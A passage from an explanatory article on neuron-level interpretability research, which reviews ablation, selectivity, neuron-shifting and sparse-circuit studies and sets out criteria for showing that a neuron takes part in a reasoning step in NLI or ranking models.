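Here $\lambda$ is the dose applied to the earlier neurons, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on them, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. If the slope is negative, the later neuron opposes the earlier ones when they are intact, and this opposition fades as the researcher weakens them. The margin therefore falls less than it would if only the earlier neurons changed. In one model, such a neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 over the range of doses.

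Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components already opposed the earlier neurons before the ablation, although the result can look as if the network repairs itself. Of 81 later neurons and similar components, 52 worked against the earlier neurons and 16 worked with them. These components were selected for their connection to words for true and false, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. An ablation in the last layer before pooling leaves few later layers that could compensate, while one in a cross-encoder or a lower block leaves many more.

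### Selective neurons aren't always important

It is tempting to assume that a neuron with a clear pattern must matter. Morcos and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in three image networks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST), one for small photos in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and one for the larger ImageNet collection. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

$\text{selectivity} = \dfrac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$

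Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.8. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images increased.

Selectivity hardly predicted importance. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the small-photo network, where more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. The results were similar with a measure that also counts a unit's information about several classes.

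Redundancy may explain part of this. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a later study that confirmed the results for single units, but in which selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when several units were ablated together. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also cites work in which removing units selective for the orientation of edges did more damage than removing less selective ones. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as edges. In an NLI network, the classes are the three labels, so a neuron for clashing colours is selective for a feature. The Morcos result is a good reason to test that neuron's importance, but it doesn't predict the outcome.

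Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, drew a related distinction between the information a network encodes and the information it uses. They studied a multilingual version of BERT that represents each word with 768 neurons per layer, and made three rankings of the neurons by how much information they carry about grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. Two rankings came from classifiers trained to predict the property. The third compared each neuron's average activation for different values of the property, such as masculine and feminine.

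Researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by training a classifier on the top ones, but the choice of classifier can distort the result. In some cases, one classifier did better with randomly chosen neurons than another did with its own top-ranked ones. Antverg and Belinkov therefore also changed the neurons' activations and checked whether the model predicted a different form of the same word, such as "made" instead of "makes".

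Ablation had surprisingly little effect. In most cases, they could set 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons to zero without increasing the number of wrong words. Shifting the neurons towards another value of the property worked much better:

$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \alpha_k \left( q_k(z') - q_k(z) \right)$

Here $h_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$, $q_k(z)$ is its average for the current value of the property, $q_k(z')$ is its average for the new value, and $\alpha_k$ sets the size of the shift. For gender in Spanish, shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 made 49 per cent of the predicted words wrong, and in 37 per cent of all predictions only the gender was wrong. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero made only 1 per cent of the predicted words wrong, and none of these errors was in gender alone.

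The comparison isn't entirely fair to ablation, because the top-ranked neuron was shifted by as much as eight times the average difference between the two genders, probably far beyond its natural range. Smaller shifts changed fewer words in the intended way. Still, the rankings differed in how well they identified neurons that the model uses. For Spanish number in the last layer, the simple comparison of averages led to the intended change in 40 per cent of predictions with 80 neurons. One of the classifier-based rankings reached only 16 per cent with 140 neurons, although its classifier was generally the more accurate of the two.

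### Small groups of neurons that control an answer

Other evidence shows that individual neurons can have large and predictable effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small groups of neurons, or circuits, that produce a particular behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, they used pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured the score of "are" minus the score of "is". They scored each neuron's importance with a method called RelP:

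$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \left( v(x) - v(x') \right) \dfrac{\partial m}{\partial v}$

$v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are the neuron's activations on the two inputs, and $m$ is the difference between the verb scores. To calculate the derivative, they treat certain nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers, which makes the estimate less noisy and requires only one backward pass through the network. They then keep the highest-scoring neurons, set all others to their average, and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

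$\text{faithfulness} = \dfrac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$

"Nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. For example, if the score difference is 4.0 in the full model, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0 with nothing, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated only the circuit, to check that the behaviour disappears. On sentences not used to select the neurons, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. It took about as many sparse autoencoder features to do the same.

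Arora and colleagues then studied 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 important neurons, and sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model answer with the capitals of other states. They chose the scaling factor separately for each group, which made it easier to find an effect.

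The strongest result comes from one neuron in the "say a capital" group, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues scaled it by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. On most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". We would expect this if the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital.

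These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, who found that selective units don't tend to be important. Arora and colleagues searched for important neurons first, then found that some of them have meaningful descriptions. A researcher who starts from a neuron's top word pairs is starting from selectivity, as Morcos and colleagues did, so a convincing list doesn't guarantee that the neuron is important.

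### When is a neuron part of a reasoning step?

To claim that a neuron is part of a reasoning step, a researcher would have to show three things:

1. **The neuron detects the relation.** Its activation depends on how the two sentences relate, not on a single word or on repeated words.
2. **The signal reaches the output.** Changing the activation changes the scores of the labels more than changing a random neuron of similar activity does.
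3. **The answer changes as the relation predicts.** Replacing the activation for a clash with the activation for a match moves the answer away from contradiction, and the reverse replacement moves it towards contradiction.

For a neuron that detects clashing colours on the same garment, the predictions might be:

| Premise and hypothesis | Replacement | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Red shirt, green shirt | 0.60 → 0.10 | Away from contradiction |
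| Red shirt, red shirt | 0.10 → 0.60 | Towards contradiction |
| Red shirt and standing, green shirt and sitting | 0.60 → 0.10 | Still a contradiction |
| Red shirt, green hat | 0.10 → value from another compatible pair | Little change |

In the first row, the label may not change even if the network uses the neuron, because the other 49 pooled values still come from a sentence with a green shirt, and some of them may also count against entailment. It is therefore important to state the expected direction in advance and measure the margin. The third row tests whether the network can still use the conflicting postures when the colour signal is missing.

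A limited search in October 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 that shows all three for a neuron in an NLI network or a cross-encoder. In the closest experiment, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (*Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, 2024) ranked the neurons in MonoBERT, a cross-encoder that ranks search results, by their contribution to judging a passage relevant or not relevant. They then set the top neurons to zero and measured the quality of the resulting rankings.

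Zeroing the top 1 per cent of the neurons for "not relevant" reduced ranking quality by 52 per cent on data similar to the training data, and by an average of 48 per cent on five other datasets. Zeroing only the top 0.1 per cent, about 200 neurons, reduced it by 43 and 36 per cent respectively. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers changed the results by less than 1 per cent, averaged over 50 draws. This is strong evidence that the selected neurons affect the output, but the study doesn't describe what any of them responds to. In their 2026 study, Vast and colleagues did not ablate their highest-ranked neurons.
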